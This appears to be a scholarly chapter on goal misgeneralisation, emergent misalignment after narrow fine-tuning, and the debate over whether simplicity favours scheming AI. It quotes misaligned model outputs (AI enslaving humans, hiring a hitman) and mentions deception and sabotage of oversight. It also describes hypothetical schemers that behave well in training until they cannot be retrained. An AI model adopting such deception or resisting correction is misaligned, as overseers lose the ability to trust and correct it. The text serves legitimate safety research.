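Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that many examples of goal misgeneralisation depend on very simple systems. He accepts that goals may misgeneralise to some degree, but argues that the range of likely mistakes narrows as systems become more capable and meet more kinds of environment. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, whether it would collect keys and leave the chests shut. It replied that this would be a poor strategy, because the game rewards opened chests. Thorstad is mainly arguing against the claim that AI systems will seek power on a catastrophic scale, which he says would require far more misgeneralisation than any existing example shows.

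He is right about that last point, since an agent that hoards keys is poor evidence of a catastrophe. The conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence. It shows that the model can describe what the game rewards, but an agent can have the information it needs and still pursue something else, as when the agent followed its partner to the wrong spheres even though it could observe every penalty.

Shah and colleagues also found an example in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten worked problems in which it had to ask for two unknown values before doing a sum. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it often asked "What's 6?", although the instructions told it to answer once it knew all the values. So a large system trained on varied text can misgeneralise too, but this mistake was harmless and Gopher dates from 2021.

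The CoinRun results partly support Thorstad's view that broader training helps, since moving the coin in a small share of training levels fixed most of the problem. However, training has to vary the right features. The agent in the 2023 replication had seen 100,000 different levels, but the coin was at the right-hand end in all of them. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training without anyone noticing. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the Covid-19 pandemic, when she always met friends in restaurants. It might keep booking restaurants after she came to prefer video calls.

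None of these experiments shows how often advanced systems will misgeneralise. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to display the failure, so the examples reveal little about how likely it is. Brown and Young's study is less open to this criticism because they tested every pair of objects, whatever the result. They defend using small mazes by arguing that large AI systems also go through several stages of training, and that a controlled setting lets researchers vary those stages systematically. Training hundreds of large language models to compare different training orders would be far too expensive.

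The strong effect of crosses is probably due to the use of small convolutional networks and may not carry over to other architectures. The effect of a shared feature is more likely to carry over, because any agent that already scores well on a new task has less left to learn from it. Brown and Young also cite earlier studies in which the first data an agent was trained on disproportionately influenced what it learned later.

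## Language models after fine-tuning

The maze agents carried values from their first stage of training into their second. Language models also go through two stages of training, on a much larger scale. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, across trillions of words of text. The result, called a base model, can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. In fine-tuning, also called post-training, engineers train the base model on a much smaller set of examples to turn it into an assistant.

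When a network is fine-tuned, everything it learned in pretraining is part of its inductive bias, because it affects how the network generalises from the new examples. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) that a pretrained network can have entirely different inductive biases from one trained from scratch.

A language model can have a value that no fine-tuning example taught it but that came from the pretraining text, which is also training data.

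### The base model as a prior

Many fine-tuning methods use a reward model, a network trained to score answers as people would. Engineers usually take a language model, replace its output with a single number, and train it on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. In the standard method, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. If A scores 2 points higher than B, this probability is 88 per cent.

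The engineers then fine-tune a language model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. The ideal result is

π_r(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × e^(βr(x,y)) / Z.

Here π_base(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, β sets how much the scores count, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula has the same form as Bayes's theorem, with the starting model as the prior. Suppose the starting model answers a question with "Love" 60 per cent of the time and "Freedom" 10 per cent of the time. If both answers get the same score, "Love" remains six times as likely after fine-tuning. The two become equally likely if "Freedom" scores higher by ln 6 / β, or about 1.8 when β is 1.

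### Love and freedom

Pretraining can affect the result a second time, because the reward model also starts out as a language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. In earlier work, some of the team had such reward models score every possible one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, and a Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

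The new study used 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing ever, and a list of words that psychologists associate with agency (achieving individual goals) or communion (relationships with others). For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success" higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words such as "friends" higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists consider a medium effect. On average, a Gemma-based model's ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama-based model's included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

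A second word list gave less clear results. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But when asked for the *worst* thing, Llama-based models also ranked the authority words higher, and Gemma-based models also ranked the loyalty and sanctity words higher. Some of these differences may therefore reflect a model's tendency to score certain words highly whatever the question.

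Since the ten models came from several developers, Christian and colleagues also trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps, and then persisted. They also trained models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. More data reduced the gap, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

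Reward models built on Qwen, a family from Alibaba, favoured communion even more strongly than those built on Gemma, and still differed from both the Gemma and Llama models after training on 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from another team, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. But that team's training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, so the result is weaker evidence about standard training.

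The narrowing is to be expected if the base model acts as a prior, and a value that the comparisons barely cover could take far more data to change. Christian and colleagues similarly warn that they tracked only two dimensions of value through training.

They found the same difference in the language models themselves, including the pretrained versions of the two small ones. In all 21 pairings of fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the Llama model leaned more towards "Freedom" and the Gemma model more towards "Love", and the gap generally grew with size. This is good evidence that the difference began in pretraining, but not that the pretraining text caused it, because the two families also differ in architecture and training method.

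### Insecure code

Fine-tuning can also bring out values that nobody intended to teach. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that the team first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered without comment with code that contained a security flaw. On new programming tasks, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected.

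The team then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another language model to judge the answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to selected questions 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original. Its answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The effect was almost absent in weaker models, while the rate of misaligned answers reached about 50 per cent in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model.

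At least two rules fit the 6,000 examples: "write insecure code" and "be a malicious assistant". Betley and colleagues compared the model with three controls. They trained one on secure code and another on answers that complied with harmful requests. They trained the third on the same insecure code, but in its examples the users asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class. None of the controls became misaligned in a similar way. The third is the most informative because a helpful assistant would also write insecure code for a user who asked for it. The researchers infer that the effect depends on the intent the examples suggest, not only on their content.

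Fine-tuning on data without code can also cause misalignment. The team told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue nearly 15,000 number sequences, and fine-tuned another copy on the sequences without the instruction. Numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, came up often in the sequences. The fine-tuned copy gave misaligned answers, especially to questions in the same format as its training data. Similarly, the insecure-code models were more misaligned when asked to answer in the form of Python code. These models therefore learned something between "misbehave only when writing code" and "misbehave always", much as some game-playing agents learned behaviour between two goals.

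### Replications and doubts

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the effect after fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health answers were wrong, whereas in code 75 per cent had to be insecure. Training on real programming tasks where the model had learned to cheat did not cause broad misalignment, but it increased deception and sabotage of oversight.

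Further fine-tuning on good examples can greatly reduce the effect, but may not remove it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on secure code for only 35 steps, and the misaligned answers almost disappeared. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model passed the standard tests, but still sometimes gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the insecure-code training data.

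*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is more brittle than earlier work implied. As in earlier work, a few good examples seemed to realign the models almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the researchers removed that difference, the models could switch back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. A network may therefore rely on length, which is easier to learn than intent, when length distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

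The usual test can also miss changes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and dataset. In one, models fine-tuned on insecure code scored zero on the test's eight standard questions, but a measure of discrimination rose by 0.18. In another, a dataset of misaligned mathematics left the score at zero but raised deception by 0.31. Across all 104, the score was a useful guide to the overall size of the change but left about 40 per cent of the variation between behaviour profiles unexplained.

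### Three explanations

One explanation is that narrow fine-tuning undoes earlier safety training, as the full title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests. This explanation doesn't rely on simplicity, or directly on traits learned in pretraining, although the behaviour that returns may come from pretraining. Two results show that it is incomplete. Wang and colleagues found similar misalignment in a version of GPT-4o with no training to refuse harmful requests, and Betley and colleagues found it in a base model, which had no post-training. The base model answered every question with code, so they had to embed their questions in a programming task. It was sometimes unclear whether an answer, such as a program that displayed "join my cult", was misaligned or just insecure.

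The models fine-tuned on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, which is hard to explain if they had lost their safety training. But a partial loss of that training may still contribute to misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some, even though they do not suggest a malicious assistant.

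The second explanation, from Wang and colleagues, is that a model learns many personas from its pretraining text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious personas because they make such answers more likely, and these personas also produce other bad behaviour. To test this, the team looked for directions in GPT-4o's internal activity that became stronger after fine-tuning. They selected the ten with the most control over misalignment from 2.1 million candidates. The strongest was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the activity of misaligned models suppressed them.

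Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar directions in four models with publicly available weights. Strengthening a single direction produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text connected with these directions, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This makes it plausible that the personas came from such text, but a stronger test would be to remove the stories and repeat the pretraining.

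These experiments show that the personas are responsible for much of the effect. They do not explain why training strengthens a persona when a narrower change, such as a rule limited to code, would also make insecure code more likely. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the view of post-training as selecting a persona learned in pretraining does not predict how coherent that persona will be, or whether it accounts for all of the model's behaviour.

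A third explanation appeals to something like simplicity. Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo and others found the general solution much easier to reach than a narrow one, using measures of efficiency and stability. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises a similar argument that the general solution is more stable, has a lower loss, and has more influence on the text the model learned to predict in pretraining. If its loss is lower, the two solutions are not exactly tied. The last property depends on the pretraining text, so this explanation overlaps with the second.

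Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving wrong answers. A score conveys far less information than a written example, yet the model still became broadly misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. The researchers suggest that misalignment is "easy to specify" because the model already represents it.

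### Simple for a network that has read the text

The persona and simplicity explanations are compatible if pretraining changes which rules are simple for the network. Suppose a network without pretraining would need 5,000 bits to describe "write insecure code" and 50,000 to describe "be a malicious assistant", because the second rule requires some idea of harm in medicine, politics and marriage. A preference for short descriptions would then favour the narrow rule about code.

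Now suppose the network has been trained on thousands of stories about villains. It may need only 20 bits to specify a malicious character it already represents, and 30 bits to specify one and confine the malice to code. Under a prior that halves the weight for every extra bit, the broad rule is now 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable as the narrow one. The preference for short descriptions is the same in both cases, but training on the stories has reversed which rule has the shorter description.

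The same possibility came up earlier with the household robot, whose network might need only a short description of "what the owner wants" because it had already been trained on text about people's wishes. Emergent misalignment suggests that such training can also shorten the description of unwanted goals. However, the arithmetic overstates how clearly the model chose the broad rule. A model that had fully adopted that rule should give misaligned answers far more often than 20 per cent of the time, and the format of the question should matter less.

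Zhang and colleagues tested whether a misaligned model's answers reflect the pretrained model it came from. They scored both models' answers to the same questions and found an average correlation of about 0.3, which means the pretrained model's scores account for roughly 9 per cent of the variation in the misaligned model's scores between questions. A model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how well aligned its answers were afterwards. Pretraining therefore seems to matter, but it does not fully determine the scores, which also differed noticeably between fine-tuning datasets.

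The team also tried several learning-rate schedules. None produced a run with clearly better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the claim that the broad solution is easy to reach. But every run started from the same pretrained network, so the results can't show whether the network's architecture or its pretraining data made that solution easy to reach.

### Training one value and getting others

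The effects of fine-tuning for a desirable value can also spread beyond that value. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models from three families on 15 values, including honesty, creativity, justice and deception. The study defines a value as a trait that readers can recognise in a model's text, so it does not test what a model pursues. For each value, the team selected pairs of answers in which only one answer expressed the value, and always rewarded that answer. They then had the models write about 212 political issues and used another language model to label the values in the writing.

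Training for creativity also produced innovation, training for justice produced fairness, and training for honesty produced respect and transparency. These spillovers are weak evidence of a bias, because the words in each group are close in meaning and the selected answers probably expressed the related values too. The team also measured the spillovers while the model had a written instruction to express the target value. The table gives the average percentage of texts that expressed the target value, with and without the instruction and the training.

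| Model | Neither | Instruction only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1, post-trained | 2.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| OLMo 2, post-trained | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |

In post-trained models, most of the change came from the instruction. Training alone had a larger effect on base models.

Some of the other side effects are harder to explain by similar words. Training for any of the values made models express more empathy and validate users more. Training for honesty, empathy or legality made models refuse more of 500 harmful requests, and training for deception or violence made them refuse fewer. Training for creativity lowered refusals more than training for deception or violence did. Arora and colleagues note that the answers expressing positive values did not all come from safety datasets, but the selected answers could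 still have differed in other ways.

The study also shows earlier training resisting later training. Base models trained for deception expressed it more often than any other value, while post-trained models given the same training most often expressed transparency, accountability and understanding. The amount of training data did not determine which values the models learned to express. At the standard setting, justice appeared in about 50 per cent of texts after 3,590 training pairs, but curiosity appeared in only 14 per cent after 15,758. The test may explain some of this difference, because essays on political issues give models more opportunities to express justice than curiosity.

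### Telling simplicity from earlier text

The most direct way to test the influence of pretraining text is to change it and keep the network the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Adding more documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, while adding more about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

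This is stronger evidence about text than any comparison between Llama and Gemma, but it concerns misalignment in general, not the spread of misalignment from a narrow task. Inductive bias also still plays a part. A document describing a well-behaved AI does not determine how a model should answer a bored user, so the network had to generalise from one to the other.

To show that a simplicity bias determined the outcome, researchers would first need a measure of simplicity that, unlike ease of learning, does not depend on the text the network has already been trained on. They could then pretrain networks of the same design on different collections of text, some without stories about villains, and fine-tune them all on insecure code. If misalignment spread equally in all of them, the stories would not be the cause. If it spread only in networks trained on the stories, a simplicity bias might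 still have contributed, but the text would have determined what it favoured.

The opposite experiment would keep the text fixed and change the network's preference for simple functions, for example through its activation functions. If this preference leads networks to learn the broad rule instead of the narrow one, a network with a weaker preference should learn the narrow rule more often. Researchers would have to check that the two networks had learned the pretraining text equally well, because a network that had learned less about villains might also learn the narrow rule. Neither Tice and colleagues, who varied the text, nor Zhang and colleagues, who varied the training schedule, changed this preference.

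## The argument that simplicity favours scheming

Researchers discovered the unintended goals of the maze agents and the fine-tuned language models by testing them in new situations. A scheming model would be harder to detect, because it behaves well in training so that it can pursue another goal later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the term for models that do this to gain power for themselves or for other AI systems. Many researchers call this behaviour deceptive alignment. Carlsmith considered a model that is somewhat more capable than humans, has goals, understands its own situation and was trained with standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. He estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that such a model would be scheming.

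Suppose the household robot wants floors to stay clear permanently. It also knows that its makers retrain any robot that breaks up a jigsaw. It therefore leaves the jigsaw alone, asks before moving anything, and earns the same approvals as a robot that cares about its owner's wishes. The two robots act differently only once the scheming one believes nobody can retrain it.

More varied training would not easily break this tie. In CoinRun, researchers could separate "get the coin" from "go right" by moving the coin, but a schemer that understood the test would fetch the coin wherever it was. If the scheming and honest models always act alike in training, they get the same score, and inductive bias determines which one training produces. The tie is exact only if the schemer never slips up and its extra planning never lowers its score.

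### Hubinger's argument

Evan Hubinger argued in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, that inductive bias probably favours scheming models. He assumed that training is hard and varied enough that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its trainers want. He borrowed an analogy about three people who all obey the Bible. Jesus obeys because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible requires. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but obeys because he fears hell. A model could likewise have the trainers' goal built in, have a goal that points to its own knowledge of what the trainers want, or have an unrelated goal and a reason to act as the trainers want.

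Hubinger next treats a model as a world model, a search procedure that looks for good actions, and a goal. The length of its description is then

K(model) = K(world model) + K(search) + K(goal).

All three kinds of model need the same knowledge of the world and an equally good search procedure, so any difference in their simplicity comes from their goals. Researchers call the place where a model holds its goal the "goal slot".

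A model with the trainers' goal built in has to contain a full description of that goal. A model that instead has a pointer to the goal can use a shorter description, but the pointer still has to identify the right thing. Hubinger compares it to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is a short rule that fails if the first thing is a person. A schemer's goal can be almost anything, such as "gold coins, for ever", provided it extends far enough into the future to make playing along with training worthwhile. The schemer works out what the trainers want as it runs, so its goal doesn't need to describe what they want. As the trainers' objective becomes more complicated, the other two models' goals get longer while the schemer's stays the same length. A preference for short descriptions should therefore favour the schemer once the objective is complicated enough.

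Hubinger calls this a simplified picture and accepts that the schemer does worse on speed. It has to work out that behaving well will help it get gold coins before it can act, whereas an honest model can start on the task. He doubts that this disadvantage will do much to prevent scheming. The smallest networks that can fit the training data often generalise worst, and he takes this to suggest that a preference for speed makes models less capable. But a network's size is only a rough guide to how much reasoning it does, so this is weak evidence about how much a few extra steps of planning would disadvantage a schemer.

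All this assumes that training reaches much the same model whatever route it takes. Hubinger makes a separate argument for when the route matters. Early in training, a model may pick up rough goals, such as liking gold things. If gradient descent extends those goals into the distant future, a model that understands its training has an immediate reason to use everything it knows about the trainers' wishes to score well. Carlsmith questions whether gradient descent could make that change in small steps that each improve the score.

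### Three meanings of "simple"

Carlsmith finds discussions of this argument vague about what simplicity means, and he separates three notions, two of which are rewriting simplicity and parameter simplicity. Rewriting simplicity is the length of the program that results from rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Hubinger mostly uses this notion. It depends on the choice of language, as the simplicity of "grue" does. Parameter simplicity is the number of the network's parameters that the algorithm takes up. Carlsmith prefers it because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate, though he admits he does not know exactly how to measure it.

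He calls the third notion trivial simplicity, because it only means being more probable in advance. Suppose one of 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, and all are equally suspect. "The murderer is a man" is simple in this sense because its probability is about one half, so one bit of evidence can establish it. Identifying a particular resident as the murderer takes about 10 bits. If scheming is simple only in this sense, the argument that simplicity makes it likely is circular.

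A preference for simple models could work in two ways. In the first, a simpler goal takes up fewer parameters, and the network can use the spare ones to score higher. Carlsmith finds this the most convincing reason to think that simplicity matters. In the second, training favours simple models even when simplicity doesn't improve the score, as random networks favour simple functions before training. The same saving in parameters can have very different effects in the two cases.

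### The cost of pointing at a goal

Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters a concept such as honesty could take up. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1 per cent of them, or 10 billion, to concepts of that complexity, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes about a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save 999,999 parameters, about one millionth of the network, by leaving honesty out of its goal slot.

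A schemer also has to understand honesty in order to fake it, so counting the complexity of that concept only against an honest model overstates the schemer's advantage in simplicity. The relevant measure is the extra complexity needed to turn a concept the network already has into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but for someone who understands both, pursuing it does not obviously require more machinery than pursuing pleasure.

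The pointers could still differ in length. Imagine that the network stores its concepts in a numbered list, with pleasure at 15 and *wabi-sabi* at 125,355. The first number takes 4 bits to write and the second takes 17. A schemer can use whichever suitable goal has the lowest number, while an honest model has to use the intended one, whatever its number. Carlsmith considers this the best form of the simplicity argument, although he does not think networks literally contain such lists.

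To see how much it could matter, he supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own string, so an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits per concept on average. If the simplest suitable non-scheming goal has a pointer of average length, and each bit takes one parameter, the schemer saves at most 50 parameters. In a trillion-parameter model that is

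50 / 10^12 = 1 / (2 × 10^10),

or one part in 20 billion.

The arithmetic is correct, but the limit applies to the average concept. A single concept could have a pointer a million bits long and raise the average by only a billionth of a bit, so the result assumes that the honest goal does not need an unusually long pointer. It also assumes that one parameter per bit is enough to connect a concept to behaviour. Carlsmith presents the estimate as an aid to intuition and expects the details to be tricky.

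How much saving 50 parameters matters depends on how simplicity affects which model training produces. Freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion would hardly change a model's score. But under a prior that halves a model's weight for every extra bit, saving 50 bits makes the schemer 2^50, or about 10^15, times as probable, however large the network is. Carlsmith avoids this conclusion because he does not assume that gradient descent chooses models in proportion to such a prior.

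Under that prior, any other difference between the models would matter just as much. Carlsmith suggests that a schemer may need extra parameters to reason about when to play along and when to stop. If that machinery took 100 bits, the honest model would be ahead by a factor of 2^50 instead. Hubinger's assumption that everything except the goal cancels out therefore has to hold almost exactly, to within a few dozen bits in a system of trillions. In his talk, he doesn't settle on a total. He says that honest models may be at a disadvantage of 10 bits, which would be fairly easy to overcome, or of 10,000, which might require a different kind of training.

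### The simplest possible goal

If training selected strongly for the simplest goal, the model might end up with one unrelated to its training task. Carlsmith's example is a model trained to collect gold coins that ends up wanting to maximise hydrogen, because hydrogen is the easiest thing to specify in a detailed model of physics. He doubts this prediction, and most accounts of scheming describe goals that grew out of the training task, such as "get gold things for ever".

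A defender of the argument could say that concepts used often in training become easier to point to. That would explain the gold, but it would also help the honest model, since the task itself comes up in training more often than anything else.

The search for simplicity could also remove the motive for scheming. On the usual account, a schemer complies with training so that training won't change its goal. If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones regardless of behaviour, complying does not protect the goal. Carlsmith reports Hubinger's answer that a model might still comply in case its goal is the one the inductive biases favour. Carlsmith objects that a model would have no reason to expect this if it could see that its goal was not the simplest.

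### Counting goals

A closely related argument counts goals instead of comparing their lengths. Suppose every concept in the numbered list has a pointer of exactly 50 bits. All goals are then equally simple, but if one concept in 1,000 would motivate scheming and only one would make the model honest, schemers outnumber the honest model by about a trillion to one.

Carlsmith distinguishes a strict and a hazy version of this counting argument. In the strict version, training will probably produce a schemer because schemers outnumber non-schemers among the models that score well. He does not accept this, because it treats training as equally likely to produce any of these models. He compares it to arguing that nobody will ever build a car because most arrangements of car parts are not cars.

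In another example, Carlsmith supposes that there are 2^100 scheming goals for each non-scheming one. If each step of gradient descent can halve the range of remaining goals, 100 steps could overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million. The much larger number of scheming goals therefore need not be decisive, but the steps help only if a higher score or a bias in training favours the non-scheming goal. Carlsmith thinks the schemer's extra reasoning could give the non-scheming goal that advantage. He guesses that this reasoning hurts the schemer substantially more than any simpler goal helps it.

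The hazy version is only that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone finds a good reason to dismiss it. Carlsmith calls this version unprincipled and informal, but says it is the one that persuades him. He illustrates it with a man named Bob who eats out in a city with far more Chinese restaurants than Mexican ones. Bob may prefer Mexican food, so the number of restaurants does not settle where he went, but it seems to be some evidence.

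### The comparison with overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. They take an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that get all 992 examples right is therefore

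19,999^(100,000,000 − 992),

which has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to new problems. Someone who counted them would expect the network to overfit, yet it learned to add.

Networks can also learn the bad functions. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on new examples. These networks had near-perfect training scores but did no better than chance on a test. Their parameters were often close to those of networks that ordinary training finds, one of which scored 98.5 per cent. Ordinary training therefore avoids many bad solutions near the ones it finds.

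Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how someone divides up the outcomes. Suppose Bob ate at a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican and one Indian. Treating every restaurant as equally likely gives a 91 per cent chance that he ate Chinese food, while treating the three cuisines as equally likely gives 33 per cent. Dividing the possibilities into "Indian" and "not Indian" gives a 50 per cent chance that he ate at the only Indian restaurant. Belrose and Pope reject such reasoning altogether and put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

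Carlsmith answers in the comments that someone who knew nothing about how networks learn would have been right to take overfitting seriously. The discovery that networks generalise is evidence about their biases, but it counts against scheming only if generalising networks have some property that schemers lack. The obvious candidate is simplicity, and the dispute is about whether schemers lack it. He also asks what should replace the principle of indifference. If one of 1,000 townspeople is a murderer, with no other evidence, it seems reasonable to give each of them a small, roughly equal chance of being the murderer.

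That is a fair reply to the complete rejection of indifference, but it does less to justify a figure as high as 25 per cent, because there is an obvious way to divide the possibilities in the murderer example but not in the space of goals. The extra reasoning that a schemer needs is another reason to treat the two kinds of model differently, as Carlsmith himself says.

### Counting algorithms

Hubinger replies in the same comments that Belrose and Pope counted functions, which are complete lists of answers, when they should have counted the algorithms that produce those answers. A simple function leaves more of the program free to vary, so more programs compute it. Similarly, more of a network's parameter settings compute a simple function.

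In the addition example, suppose programs are strings of 20,000 bits and 200 bits are enough to specify addition. The other 19,800 bits can then take any value without affecting the answers. A program that memorises the 992 sums needs about 14.3 bits for each, or 14,173 in all, even if the code that looks them up takes no space. That leaves at most 5,827 bits free. Memorising programs compute vastly more functions, but there are about 2^13,973 programs that add for every one that memorises. Counting algorithms therefore gives the correct prediction that the learner will generalise.

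Hubinger then applies the same method to goals. Suppose the honest goal takes 50 bits to specify, the instruction "pursue the following for ever" takes 10, and filling in what follows takes 60. Each complete scheming goal then takes 70 bits and is less probable than the honest one by a factor of 2^20. But there are 2^60 such goals, so their combined weight is 2^60 × 2^(−70) = 2^(−10). The honest goal's weight is 2^(−50), so scheming is more probable by a factor of 2^40, or about a trillion to one. Scheming can therefore be more probable overall even if the simplest individual goal is honest.

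The calculation assumes that any way of filling in the last 60 bits gives a goal that leads to competent scheming. If only one in 2^45 does, the schemers' total weight falls to 2^(−55), and the honest goal outweighs them by 32 to 1. Most random strings do not describe anything, so the assumption matters a good deal. Another commenter pointed out that Hubinger had also counted only one non-scheming goal, though many goals closely tied to reward might do equally well in training. Hubinger agreed that this complicates the model.

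Belrose objected that favouring short programs exponentially is a substantive assumption, even if it is called indifference. Hubinger replied that the weighting follows from treating each bit of the program as a fair coin flip. Both descriptions are accurate, but the coin flips assume a programming language, and they do not show that a neural network weights programs in the same way. Belrose thinks deep learning resembles Solomonoff's prior too little to support any conclusion about scheming.

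Counting algorithms therefore answers the objection that the argument would predict overfitting, but it does not show that schemers are more common among trained networks. The right thing to count would be settings of the network's parameters. Hubinger says he would be happy to do that, but thinks nobody understands the parameter space well enough. Drawing networks at random worked for functions of seven bits, but it would not help here because a random draw would almost never produce a network that can plan.

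### Whether models have a goal slot

Both versions of Hubinger's argument need a goal that can change while the rest of the model stays the same. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger argued that training may produce something like this, because search generalises very well and is a relatively simple procedure. The resulting models would search for actions that do well by some internal criterion.

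Belrose and Pope think a separate slot for goals would be too inefficient, because a model that can serve any goal has to keep knowledge its present goal doesn't need and give up shortcuts that work only for the task it was trained on. Engineers also tend to get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separate parts. A commenter replied that evolution also shaped whole organisms, and they turned out to be very modular. This shows that training a system as a whole doesn't rule out separate parts, but organs are much easier to separate from each other than goals are from skills.

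Even a model that contains an explicit criterion might not pursue it in the way the argument requires. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for operations, and a second network picks the plan least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the system considered far more plans, they think it would probably find ones that exploit flaws in the second network, such as telling staff to clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. They would not expect it to start blackmailing the hospital's managers. This is a good objection to treating every internal score as an ambition, but it applies less well to a system that checks its plans against a detailed model of their consequences.

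Belrose and Pope go further and argue that goals are only a way of describing behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Natural selection could not favour one aim over the other, because snapping at either brought in the same number of flies. On their view, there is no hidden fact about the frog's true goal, and selection only had to produce the right behaviour in the situations frogs meet.

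This removes the puzzle about the frog, but it gives no reason to expect the honest model rather than the schemer. Belrose and Pope accept that two systems with different goals must behave differently in some possible situation. The honest model and the schemer behave differently when nobody can retrain them, so we can still ask which one training produces, even without mentioning goals.

### One rule or a rule with exceptions

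Simplicity can also seem to favour the honest model. *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?* gives the example of asking a future version of Siri, Apple's assistant, to tell a story. Siri could copy one from the internet or kidnap a great author and force them to write one. Both would satisfy the request, but the instructions for copying are much shorter, so a preference for simplicity would steer the assistant towards the harmless option. The post acknowledges that the idea is hard to make precise, since "tell me a story" is equally short whichever way the assistant carries it out.

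Simplicity can also count against scheming. "Do what the owner wants" is one rule for every situation, while "do what the owner wants unless you could get away with something else" adds an exception. Belrose and Pope make the related point that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly. A schemer, however, has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could now escape.

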